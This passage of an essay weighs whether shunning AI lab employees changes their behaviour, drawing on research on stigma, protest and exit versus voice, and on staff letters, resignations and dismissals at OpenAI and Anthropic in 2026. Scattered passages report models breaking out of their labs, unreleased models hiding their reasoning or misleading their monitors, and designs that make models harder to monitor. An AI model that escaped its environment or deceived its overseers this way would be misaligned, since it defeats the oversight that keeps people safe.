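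None of the Canberra groups tested Miller's plan, since neither court nor a conference required months of despair. Braithwaite's theory predicts that the plan would go badly, because a researcher who has to suffer for several months before anyone will forgive them has plenty of time to find friends who don't think the researcher did anything wrong.

### Closing ranks

Blake Ashforth and Glen Kreiner described how this might happen at work in *"How Can You Do It?"* (1999), a paper about what sociologists call dirty work. The term covers jobs that are physically dirty, such as collecting rubbish, jobs that seem morally dubious, and jobs that involve regular contact with people whom society looks down on. Outsiders tend to see the workers as tainted too, but many of them think well of themselves.

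Ashforth and Kreiner argue that shared stigma brings workers together. People who can't expect understanding from outsiders get it from colleagues, and over time the group develops a flattering account of its work. It can reframe the job by giving it a better purpose, as when undertakers say that they help families grieve. It can recalibrate by changing the standard so that the good parts count for more. Or it can refocus on parts of the job that carry no stigma, such as the skill it takes or the pay.

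The workers may also decide that their critics are ignorant or hypocritical and give more weight to people who support them. They may compare themselves with a group that looks worse.

All of this could plausibly happen at an AI lab. Staff can say that somebody careful has to be at the frontier, or that a competitor would be more reckless. They can enjoy the mathematics and call their critics "doomers". But an employee who has thought honestly about the danger would say some of the same things, so a critic can't tell from the words alone whether somebody is rationalising. People who worry about AI have also put up with years of ridicule, and they too have a close community and some unflattering words for outsiders.

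Ashforth and Kreiner drew on earlier studies of particular occupations and did not run an experiment. Many of those studies looked at people who had been in the job for some time, when anyone who couldn't bear the stigma had probably left. Those who remained could therefore be proud and close-knit even if stigma had hardened nobody. Miller said something similar about researchers in behaviour genetics. Critics would face a more stubborn workforce either way, but they would have reason to expect a particular friend to become more stubborn only if stigma itself hardens people.

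High status complicates the prediction, because a person whom most of the world admires can ignore some contempt and has less need of colleagues for comfort. AI researchers still have this status to some extent, which might make mild stigma ineffective and delay any closing of ranks. A campaign strong enough to take away their prestige would make contempt harder to ignore and increase their need for colleagues' support.

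Public hostility doesn't always make lab employees dismiss their critics. After an attack on Sam Altman's home in April 2026, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said that some criticism of AI was not responsible and had consequences. Duffy reports in *The attack on Sam Altman exposed a dark underbelly* that Jason Wolfe, who works on alignment at OpenAI, publicly disagreed. Wolfe thought it was bad to lump all critics together as "doomers" and to suggest that they shouldn't voice their concerns. He later read Lehane's full remarks and decided that Lehane had been clear that people had legitimate questions. Wolfe is only one employee, so his response doesn't show how a workforce behaves.

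### Hiding the employer

The most recent stories about social rejection in the technology industry come from two 2026 articles about dating, in *Wired* and *The Verge*, which other outlets retold. *Wired*'s main examples worked outside the frontier labs. Gary, the 23-year-old who tells dates that he works in AI, was at Palantir, and James, 29, was at Tesla.

*Wealthy Tech Guys Can't Get Dates Because They're So Widely Hated* (Landymore, 2026) quotes Gary as saying that people would sometimes "just straight up stop talking to me". He now says that he works in AI, but that also gets some bad reactions. Someone at OpenAI who wanted to avoid them would therefore need a vaguer answer than Gary's.

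James's problem was mostly other people's assumptions about his politics. According to Xataka, he always votes Democratic, but because he worked for Tesla, a woman asked him on their third date whether he had voted for Trump. He named his employer on the dating app Hinge and left it off another, Raya, where he did better. He met his girlfriend there, a medical student who had just moved to San Francisco and wasn't used to judging people by their jobs.

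James, like Gary, hid his employer and kept his job, but *Wired*'s article could hardly have included anyone who reacted differently. It was about current Palantir employees with dating problems, so it left out anyone who had quit after a bad date or turned down an offer from the company. A reporter looking for people who hide their employer will also miss those who are happy to mention it.

The women in these stories may not have been trying to change anyone's behaviour either. Xataka also reports on Helen, a 28-year-old from Ethiopia who had seen governments use technology to persecute people and decided she couldn't be with someone who played a part in that. If she only wants a partner whose work she can respect, it doesn't matter to her whether the men she turns down change.

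*The Verge*'s article is closer to the subject of AI, though much of the hostility in it is towards people who use the technology. *Even San Francisco Is Turning Against AI* (Landymore, 2026) describes a dating profile that tells AI users not to go out with its owner. It also relays an interview with a man at an AI safety nonprofit, who was not sure whether he would date someone who works in AI. He thought such people are mostly in it for the pay or the interest, and so don't think very hard about the effects of their work. He could be right about most of them, but he would have to get to know them to find out.

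Hiding where one works makes shunning a weaker deterrent, because people can't shun an engineer for working at a lab if they don't know the engineer works there. But hiding it from a new partner is tiring and can look dishonest later, which may be enough to make another job attractive to some people. These articles don't contain enough information to estimate how many.

### How onlookers react

Shunning can also affect people who only hear about it. A voter who hears that people are losing friends over AI may decide that AI must be dangerous, or that its critics are fanatics. The closest evidence comes from experiments on protest.

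Feinberg and Willer had found that ostracism could reform selfish players, but *The Activist's Dilemma* (2020), which they wrote with Chloe Kovacheff, was less encouraging. In six experiments with 3,399 participants, people read about or watched protests that differed in how extreme they were. Extreme actions, such as blocking a motorway or vandalising property, consistently reduced support for the movement responsible, and in five of the six experiments also reduced support for its cause. Participants thought these actions were immoral and so identified less with the people taking them. This happened even among people who were already sympathetic to the cause.

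Two years later, Brent Simpson, Willer and Feinberg studied how a radical group affects support for its more moderate allies. *Radical Flanks of Social Movements Can Increase Support for Moderate Factions* (2022) reports two experiments in which 2,772 participants read about a moderate group campaigning on climate change or animal rights. Some also read about a radical group in the same movement. When the radicals used extreme tactics, support for the moderates rose because they looked more reasonable by comparison. Radical aims alone did not have this effect.

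Markus Ostarek and colleagues found a similar pattern outside the laboratory. They surveyed roughly 1,400 people before and after the British group Just Stop Oil disrupted the M25, the motorway around London, in November 2022. The share who supported Friends of the Earth, a conventional environmental group, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%, and the rise was linked to greater awareness of Just Stop Oil. The rise was small, and other news could explain part of it.

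The findings can be reconciled because the first set of experiments measured support for the people using extreme tactics and for their cause, while the others measured support for a separate group that didn't use those tactics. Miller's campaign could make Miller unpopular and still make Habryka seem moderate, but only if onlookers saw them as belonging to different camps. They might not, since both men argue on the same forums and few outsiders follow either of them.

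Ostracism also differs from blocking a motorway because it inconveniences one person, usually in private, and many people will never hear about it. Public shaming is more like a blockade, especially if the target is a junior engineer with whom readers can sympathise. Nobody has run these experiments with AI employees as the targets, so any claim that shaming them will win or lose public support is a guess.

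### The attack on Altman's home and other threats

In April 2026, someone threw an incendiary device at Altman's house in San Francisco. Nobody was hurt. Prosecutors charged a 20-year-old man from Texas with attempted murder and attempted arson, and The Wall Street Journal reported that he had pleaded not guilty. According to the FBI's complaint, he was carrying a document about the danger of AI that also discussed killing Altman and listed the names and addresses of company leaders and investors. His lawyer said that he had been in a mental health crisis and that the case was at most a property crime.

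Campaign groups condemned the attack. The accused man had posted in an online chat run by PauseAI, which wants to halt development of advanced AI until safety catches up. The chat was open to anyone, and PauseAI said he was not a formal member. Its chief executive, Maxime Fournes, called the attack "the opposite of everything we stand for". Stop AI, another campaign group, said the man had asked on its forum whether speaking about violence would get him banned, and stopped posting after someone told him it would. Duffy reports that Stop AI also said it had removed its co-founders the year before over provocative statements about violence.

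Some X users were less careful and called the attack justified, and one called the attacker a hero. Fournes worried that more violence would discredit a peaceful movement. Doug McAdam, a sociologist at Stanford, thought the movement as a whole was gaining visibility and leverage even as people condemned its fringe. His view agrees with the experiments on radical flanks, but he was drawing on his knowledge of earlier movements and spoke within days of the attack, before anyone could have measured its effect.

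Police in San Francisco have recorded several other threats against staff at Anthropic and OpenAI, and the motives vary. The Wall Street Journal describes a man who slipped into Anthropic's lobby five days after the attack on Altman's home and told a guard that an executive was going to be killed. Another man, who had applied for a job there under a false name, allegedly threatened to skin employees' children because he believed the company had stolen his work. He said he did not actually want to hurt anyone. A third wanted a refund and wrote that he would come to the office with his pistol. Liferaft, a company that monitors threats online, counted seven times as many threats against AI executives and data centres in May as in late February, though the number fell somewhat in June. Its customers are large companies worried about such threats, so it has a commercial interest in the subject.

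There is no evidence that ordinary shunning causes violence. In none of the recorded cases did someone first shun an engineer and then attack one, and a man who threatens to shoot people over a refund may never have heard of the debate about AI risk. Calling people evil or accusing them of mass murder could more plausibly encourage an unstable stranger. But that is a concern about public language rather than shunning, and public language also includes warnings that critics sincerely believe and that lab leaders have sometimes made themselves. Nobody has shown that such language caused the attack on Altman's home.

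The threats make it harder to interpret how lab staff behave. OpenAI has long encouraged employees to take off their badges before leaving the office, and a security specialist told the Journal that AI companies increasingly discourage ordinary staff from wearing company logos. An engineer who won't tell a stranger where they work may be ashamed of the job, tired of arguments or following security advice. An angry anonymous message from a critic to that engineer is also likely to be taken for a threat, and the company's security team may be the only people who read it closely.

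## Whether staff who stay can change a lab

The main practical objection to shunning lab employees is that it could drive out worried staff who make their lab safer. That objection is much weaker if those staff achieve nothing. Most of the evidence comes from 2026, when staff at several labs signed letters, began to organise and resigned publicly, and their employers had to respond.

### Exit and voice

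In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), Albert Hirschman described the choice these employees face. He began by asking why the Nigerian railways stayed bad even though lorries competed with them for freight. The customers with the most reason to complain switched to lorries, and the managers, who could rely on public money, hardly missed their custom.

Hirschman concluded that the people who care most about quality are often the first to leave, although they would have been the best critics. The earlier example of a lab that loses its safety-minded staff fastest fits this pattern. But he also thought that voice works better when the person complaining could credibly leave, because managers can ignore someone who will obviously stay. Loyalty helps by keeping people from leaving before they have tried to change anything.

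Someone who stops using a railway no longer suffers from its late trains, but someone who quits an AI lab still lives in the world that its models affect. Hirschman saw that this gives people a good reason to stay in a harmful organisation, but also an excuse, since the worse the organisation gets, the more it seems to need them. He was thinking of American officials who privately opposed the Vietnam War and didn't resign. James Thomson, who had worked in the White House, described how the government tamed such doubters by treating them as its official critics. This eased their consciences and made their objections predictable, so everyone else could discount them in advance. A lab could treat its alignment team the same way.

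Leaving aside publicity and principle, a company has reason to give way to its staff when:

number threatening to leave × chance that they mean it × cost of losing each one > cost of what they want

*AI Company Employees Should Unionize*, an essay in favour of organising lab staff, values a good researcher at tens of millions of dollars. Suppose the figure is $30 million and managers think there is a 50% chance that a threat to leave is real. If twelve researchers threaten to leave, the lab's expected loss is $180 million. That is enough to stop a $25 million political donation, but not to win a one-month delay to a model that would earn $1 billion in that month, which would take at least 67 researchers. Leaders who already partly agree with their staff will give way sooner, but we should still expect staff to win cheap concessions long before expensive ones.

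### Joe Carlsmith's reasons for joining Anthropic

Joe Carlsmith's *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* makes a candid case for joining a lab. Carlsmith, a philosopher, spent about seven years at Open Philanthropy, much of it studying the risk from AI. In November 2025 he moved to Anthropic to help write the document that sets out how its model, Claude, should behave. He took the job even though he shares many of Geoffrey Miller's premises. He puts the chance that AI destroys humanity's future at 10% or more, and he thinks that no company has an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely and that a wiser world would not let any of them, including Anthropic, try.

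His two main reasons are that the work suits him and that he thinks it might be the best way he can help. He also thinks labs can do things that outsiders can't, such as testing safety methods on the most powerful models, publishing frightening results and telling governments when to worry. He expects Anthropic to do more good than harm, though he is less sure than he would like. In a footnote he says he is wary of counting on the company to do such things when they would seriously hurt its business.

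But Carlsmith's decision doesn't depend on that verdict. He says that an employee, by default, strengthens whatever the employer is doing, so working for a harmful company usually does harm. A particular job can still have the opposite effect, and he knows people who he thinks are doing good at places worse than Anthropic. Joe Rogero's "always" leaves out this exception, although Carlsmith bases it mostly on his intuition about people he knows and doesn't try to prove it.

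He concedes several points to the other side. Most of the danger may come from models that ignore their instructions, in which case better instructions won't help much. Campaigners for a halt may do better outside the companies, which have strong incentives to resist one. Anthropic already employs a worryingly large share of the people who work on safety, and he admits that he is making this worse. His colleagues could change his views, and people might take his arrival as an endorsement of the company, which is partly why he published his reservations.

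He also took some precautions. Anthropic has to approve what he publishes about his work there, but he can write about anything else as long as he makes clear that he speaks for himself. If he can't write as much as he wants to, he will treat that as a strong reason to leave. He intends to arrange his finances so that he can afford to quit or to see the shares fall. These are sensible ways to keep leaving a realistic option. However, he will have to judge whether to leave after months or years among people who believe in the company, and he says he is more likely to leave for better work than over an ethical objection.

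One reader asked why somebody in his position should own Anthropic shares, since they could lose a fortune by concluding that a model was unsafe. Another Anthropic employee answered that they had pledged half their shares to charity and had never noticed the money influencing them when they argued for something costly. A third commenter pointed out that people don't notice everything that influences them. The employee also argued that colleagues would give far larger sums to similar causes, so even without any shares the employee would have 99% as much altruistic reason to want Anthropic to succeed. This may well show that one person's shares hardly matter, but it also means that giving them away would not remove the bias, because an employee can want the company to make money for entirely generous reasons.

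### Capture and borrowed credibility

Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, had long told people they were deluded to think they could change AI companies from within. She eventually decided she had been making the same mistake with effective altruism, and left its forum. In her farewell she said she would not be friends with anyone who worked for an AI lab, or go to parties where she had to be nice to them. But she said they could always contact her to pass on damaging information or get help leaving, and unlike Miller, she did not ask for months of penance first.

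One reader objected that she was wrong to dismiss people like them, since they had given $30,000 to PauseAI partly because of her earlier posts. The donation is weak evidence against her view, because it shows that her years of arguing inside the movement changed what at least one member did with their money. But a sympathetic donor is much easier to persuade than a company.

Remmelt Ellen's *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* describes how a lab could neutralise staff who hope to change it. Managers can order a safety researcher to do different work, and the researcher must comply or leave. Working long hours with people on the same high salary also makes it harder for researchers to keep their own perspective. Ellen also accuses the labs of safety-washing, arguing that a safety team helps a company recruit idealistic engineers, lobby politicians and sell to customers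 even when nobody takes the team's advice.

80,000 Hours disagreed, saying that a lab job, even one outside safety, could be the best next step for some of its readers. Another commenter thought an engineer worried about safety might persuade colleagues more easily than someone who works on it full-time. Ellen asked why, if insiders were so useful, none had yet blown the whistle. The commenter answered that there was nothing to blow the whistle on because current models were not dangerous enough, a position that has become harder to defend since the break-ins of 2026.

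Vendrov gives an example of what Ellen feared. Anthropic had told him that he could help decide how it put its models to good use, but he found that it had already made most of the decisions. It was pursuing work such as automated customer support to earn money, which would help it raise more money to train bigger models. He didn't see how its main approach to alignment would keep working as models improved. But his colleagues were brilliant and he could never win arguments with them, so he concluded that he needed better arguments. When he complained that he wasn't getting to work on what he believed in, his manager advised him to work longer hours and fit it in alongside his other work.

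He was a junior employee at the time, wrote from memory more than three years later, and warns readers not to take his story as a description of the company. He found its leaders very responsive to criticism. He chose scenes that respected the spirit of the confidentiality agreements he had signed, so his account includes details of office life, such as the croissants in the kitchen, but much less about how the company made its decisions.

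Staff can also silence themselves. In a forum discussion, Nate Soares urged alignment researchers who believe that the race is insane and that everyone should stop to say so in every interview. A safety researcher at Google DeepMind replied that anyone who did this would probably lose permission to give interviews and, worse, that senior managers might come to see safety staff as troublemakers and listen to them less when it mattered. Soares thought that if staying required silence, it would be better to resign and say why. A former OpenAI researcher recalled being afraid to speak publicly even when they hardly cared whether they kept the job, so at least some employees have had more freedom to speak than they used.

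### From Altman's return to the resignations of February 2026

The most successful staff protest at an AI lab had little to do with safety. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman on 17 November 2023, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors reinstated him and resigned. Altman returned within a week, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

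The threat was highly credible because nearly everyone had signed and Microsoft had promised them jobs. But investors also wanted Altman back, and his dismissal had put at risk a deal in which employees were about to sell shares, at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. The episode shows that staff acting together can overturn a decision by the most powerful people in a lab. In this case they used that power against the board, the only body that could restrain their chief executive. Whether this made OpenAI more dangerous depends on whether the directors were right about him, and they never fully explained their reasons.

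People who left OpenAI over safety the following year achieved much less. Jan Leike, who co-led the superalignment team, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He wanted the company to devote far more effort to the problem, but it dissolved his team. His co-leader, Ilya Sutskever, left the same week. OpenAI lost these critics in much the same way that Hirschman's railways lost their best ones.

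Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, had resigned a few weeks earlier because he no longer trusted OpenAI to act responsibly. He refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected to lose shares that made up most of his family's wealth. After *Vox* reported on these agreements, OpenAI stopped enforcing them. In June, 13 current and former employees, mostly from OpenAI, publicly asked AI companies to protect staff who warn the public about risks. Ending the agreements was a real concession, and the journalist who exposed them deserves part of the credit. Former staff could speak more easily, but OpenAI did not change how it trained its models as a result.

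The February 2026 resignations had even less visible effect. According to Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), Mrinank Sharma told colleagues that "the world is in peril" but did not say exactly why he was leaving. Zoë Hitzig objected more specifically to OpenAI's advertising plans and feared that ChatGPT could manipulate its users. Their departures attracted attention because their job, as Scripps News described it, had been to build guardrails. Two weeks after Sharma published his letter, Anthropic gave up its promise to pause. His leaving did not prevent that decision, and we can't tell whether staying would have changed it.

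### Pacing the Frontier

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, more than a thousand people at competing labs published the statement "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development, as Business Today's *AI creators ask for slowdown* reported, but they did not ask any company to slow down.

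*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, a commentary on the July statement, judged that the statement went about as far as it could without losing signatories, although the commentator would have been more explicit about extinction. The DeepMind researcher who argued with Soares had doubted that even 50 lab employees would publicly ask for everyone to be shut down. The statement doesn't disprove this, because it demanded much less.

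Unusually for a staff petition, the signatories also included lab leaders, among them Dario Amodei, several of Anthropic's other founders and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (Fortune, 2026). This makes it hard to tell whether staff persuaded their leaders or the reverse. Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, later said that more senior employees tend to be more worried. If he is right, some leaders may have signed because they already agreed with the petition.

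Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic paused some training partly in response to growing concern among staff and others. But both companies were also investigating break-ins by their own models, and would have had reason to pause even if no one had signed anything. The pauses were also short. On 28 August OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than Astra, the strongest it had released.

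### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon resigned in the second week of September after three years of researching how to train models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. He thought OpenAI's staff had not absorbed what was at stake, while Anthropic's staff understood it well but had locked themselves into a race because they trusted no one else to win it. He asked other researchers whether they should keep their heads down or "take this moment to call for different conditions", but did not tell them they had to quit.

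Nolan reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%, and said the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Marks also supported Coxon. According to a *New York Times* report carried by *The Irish Times*, one Anthropic employee told a group chat that Coxon had merely said in public what they had all been saying. Six people told the *New York Times* that AI workers were now urging executives to pause.

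The executives responded within days. Altman told an OpenAI staff meeting that he was willing to slow down alongside rival labs. On 12 September Amodei published an essay calling for slower progress, and Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported him. *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a surge of public attention that began with Coxon's post and grew when the chief executives joined in.

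Coxon's resignation is the best evidence that resigning can be effective, and it worked largely because other people had stayed. Without colleagues who could confirm what he said, he would have been easier to dismiss as one unhappy former employee, and he gave them an occasion to speak. Coxon's exit and his colleagues' voice made each other more effective, although Hirschman tended to treat exit and voice as alternatives.

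Coxon does not deserve all the credit for what the executives said. Pachocki had already backed a voluntary slowdown and binding rules in a blog post the Sunday before. The July break-ins had frightened many researchers, and politicians from both parties were demanding action. Both companies were also preparing to sell shares to the public, and would have to tell investors about serious risks in any case. A chief executive who calls for an industry to slow down gives up very little until the others agree.

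### What organised staff might win

The week Coxon resigned, Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, announced the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff. It aims to win stronger safeguards and help workers collectively "hold a company to its safety commitments". She suggested that people wondering whether to leave also ask how they could use their leverage by staying.

*AI Company Employees Should Unionize* explains how staff who stay might change a lab. American law protects two or more employees who act together over their working conditions, even without a formal union. Some safety demands qualify, such as protection for whistleblowers or enough staff for safety teams. A demand to limit AI systems that improve themselves might also qualify, since these systems could automate the researchers' own jobs. Employees who strike over demands that don't qualify can lose this protection, but a lab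 would find it hard to replace dozens of its best researchers at once.

The essay also suggests a way for staff to help when companies fear that agreeing among themselves to slow down would break competition law. Staff at two labs could each promise to refuse work on a design that makes models harder to monitor, provided that staff at the other lab did the same. Neither company would then have to worry that the other was racing ahead. By the essay's own account, such a deal might be only borderline legal, and a lab outside the agreement could still build the design. The Coalition already supports interested employees and is looking into other ways of organising, according to the essay, but that doesn't yet amount to changing a company's decision.

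Individual researchers have achieved more. Curi reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had openly criticised. Employees say they also helped move OpenAI from resisting state regulation to working with legislators. The company backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last minute, an auditing bill in California. A source close to the Trump administration complained that researchers had "neutered" OpenAI. The source may have been exaggerating out of frustration, but had no obvious reason to flatter the staff.

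OpenAI said its policy positions depended on what it was seeing in its own technology. Executives were also adapting to a political backlash, and had begun to think that some regulation was inevitable and they might as well help shape it. The cancelled donation is the clearest success for staff, because it was a single decision that they had specifically opposed. It was also an easy concession for the company. As the earlier arithmetic would suggest, staff have had much more success changing donations and political positions than changing how fast their companies train new models.

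Staff have this influence because researchers with their skills are scarce. Curi describes labs as needing machine-learning researchers to build better models, and an OpenAI investor told her that chief executives must take safety seriously to keep them. The employees with the most influence are therefore often those who make the models more powerful. This is a problem for critics who would sanction capabilities staff but spare safety staff, because a worried capabilities researcher does more harm by staying than a worried safety researcher does, but may also be much more likely to get the company to listen.

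### The three dismissals at OpenAI

In early October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, over its rules on sensitive information. Wang had coined the term "pacing", which the July signatories adopted. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, the outside research group that helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in.

Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave their side in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the company's safety committees. They denied leaking a story about new models that would be harder to monitor. Korbak said he had tried to follow rules that OpenAI was still writing during the investigation. Balesni said senior leaders knew he was talking to other companies. Wang had access to an executive's email for recruitment. She said she had asked for that access to be removed, had opened a sensitive message by accident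 and had reported this within minutes.

Wiblin found the stated reasons weak and suspected that they were a pretext, partly because they differed for each person even though OpenAI dismissed all three at the same hour. OpenAI later referred to a more serious breach of trust but didn't say exactly what it was. Outsiders cannot settle the dispute, because the three have an interest in being believed and OpenAI has an interest in keeping the details private.

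Whatever the reason, the dismissals could discourage others. The three wrote that former colleagues had become afraid to speak, because they might now be fired for conduct that was normal in September. They asked OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside auditors work inside the company, to stop making its models harder to monitor, and to state clearly how staff may work with outside safety groups. They also reported that 394 OpenAI employees had signed the July statement. It would be much harder to punish that many people than to dismiss three.

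Staff continued to object. After Anthropic's shares began trading in November, Axios reported, citing more than two dozen sources, that some insiders at Anthropic and OpenAI wanted new training to stop. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*, they described unreleased models that hid their reasoning or gave misleading explanations to the people monitoring them. OpenAI replied that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow releases, and Anthropic said it might hold back "even when it costs us". Mint's *Anthropic, OpenAI employees raise AI safety concerns* describes researchers and executives as divided over whether to continue at all. Neither company announced that it would stop training.

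Staff can't object to something they don't know about, either. Anthropic circulated its draft federal law privately, and Wiblin complained that this made the draft very hard for insiders to oppose. It would have let a court halt a training run for only 45 days at a time, and only at the request of the Commerce Secretary. After heavy criticism online, the company said it would rewrite part of the text. Wiblin urged Anthropic's employees to keep up the pressure, since the changes it offered would still leave states unable to stop a dangerous run.

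### Whether outside disapproval moved anyone

None of the people who resigned or spoke out in 2026 has publicly said that losing friends made them do it. Coxon told an interviewer that the Hugging Face break-in and similar incidents had increased his fears. "It was mostly a gradual emotional thing and eventually it kind of snapped," he said. The AI commentator Andrew Curran, quoted by IBTimes UK, thought attitudes among people he knew at the labs had started to change in June, as they watched more capable and persistent models in internal tests. That was before the public knew about any of the break-ins.

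These statements are weak evidence against shunning. Someone who left a lab to win back old friends might prefer to give a nobler reason, or might not know how much the friends had mattered. But defenders of shunning need at least a few examples of people it changed, and the record of 2026 doesn't include them.

There is better evidence that friendly outsiders can strengthen an employee's doubts. In December 2022 a friend told Vendrov he was obviously unhappy at Anthropic, and he realised she was right. Some time later he read a Twitter post in which a stranger asked why Anthropic and OpenAI had both given their models the personality of a traumatised bureaucrat. He wrote to the stranger, and they talked on the phone that night. The stranger sent him to another critic, who said he knew Vendrov's boss well and didn't trust him at all. These people all thought badly of what the company was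 doing and were willing to talk to Vendrov about it.

Criticism affected Carlsmith differently. He answered the AI safety community's objections to his new job one by one, at length and in public, which suggests that its opinion mattered to him. The criticism didn't stop him from joining Anthropic. But it may have helped prompt him to state in writing, before he started, that the company could play a part in human extinction, and to set out some conditions for leaving that his critics can now hold him to.

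Disapproval of a company may also work through its staff. Wiblin thinks public criticism of the labs has achieved a lot for modest effort, partly because managers fear that employees will decide they are working for the bad guys. This is close to what Miller wants, but it works only if employees still listen to the critics. It also gives those employees an alternative to leaving, such as objecting to a particular donation or draft law.

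Fear of disapproval had also kept some lab workers quiet. Connor Leahy, who directs the American branch of the campaign group ControlAI, told the *New York Times* that people in the field had long avoided speaking publicly because they were very scared of seeming too alarmist or extreme. In September several of them saw respected colleagues say openly that AI might kill everyone, and then said it themselves.
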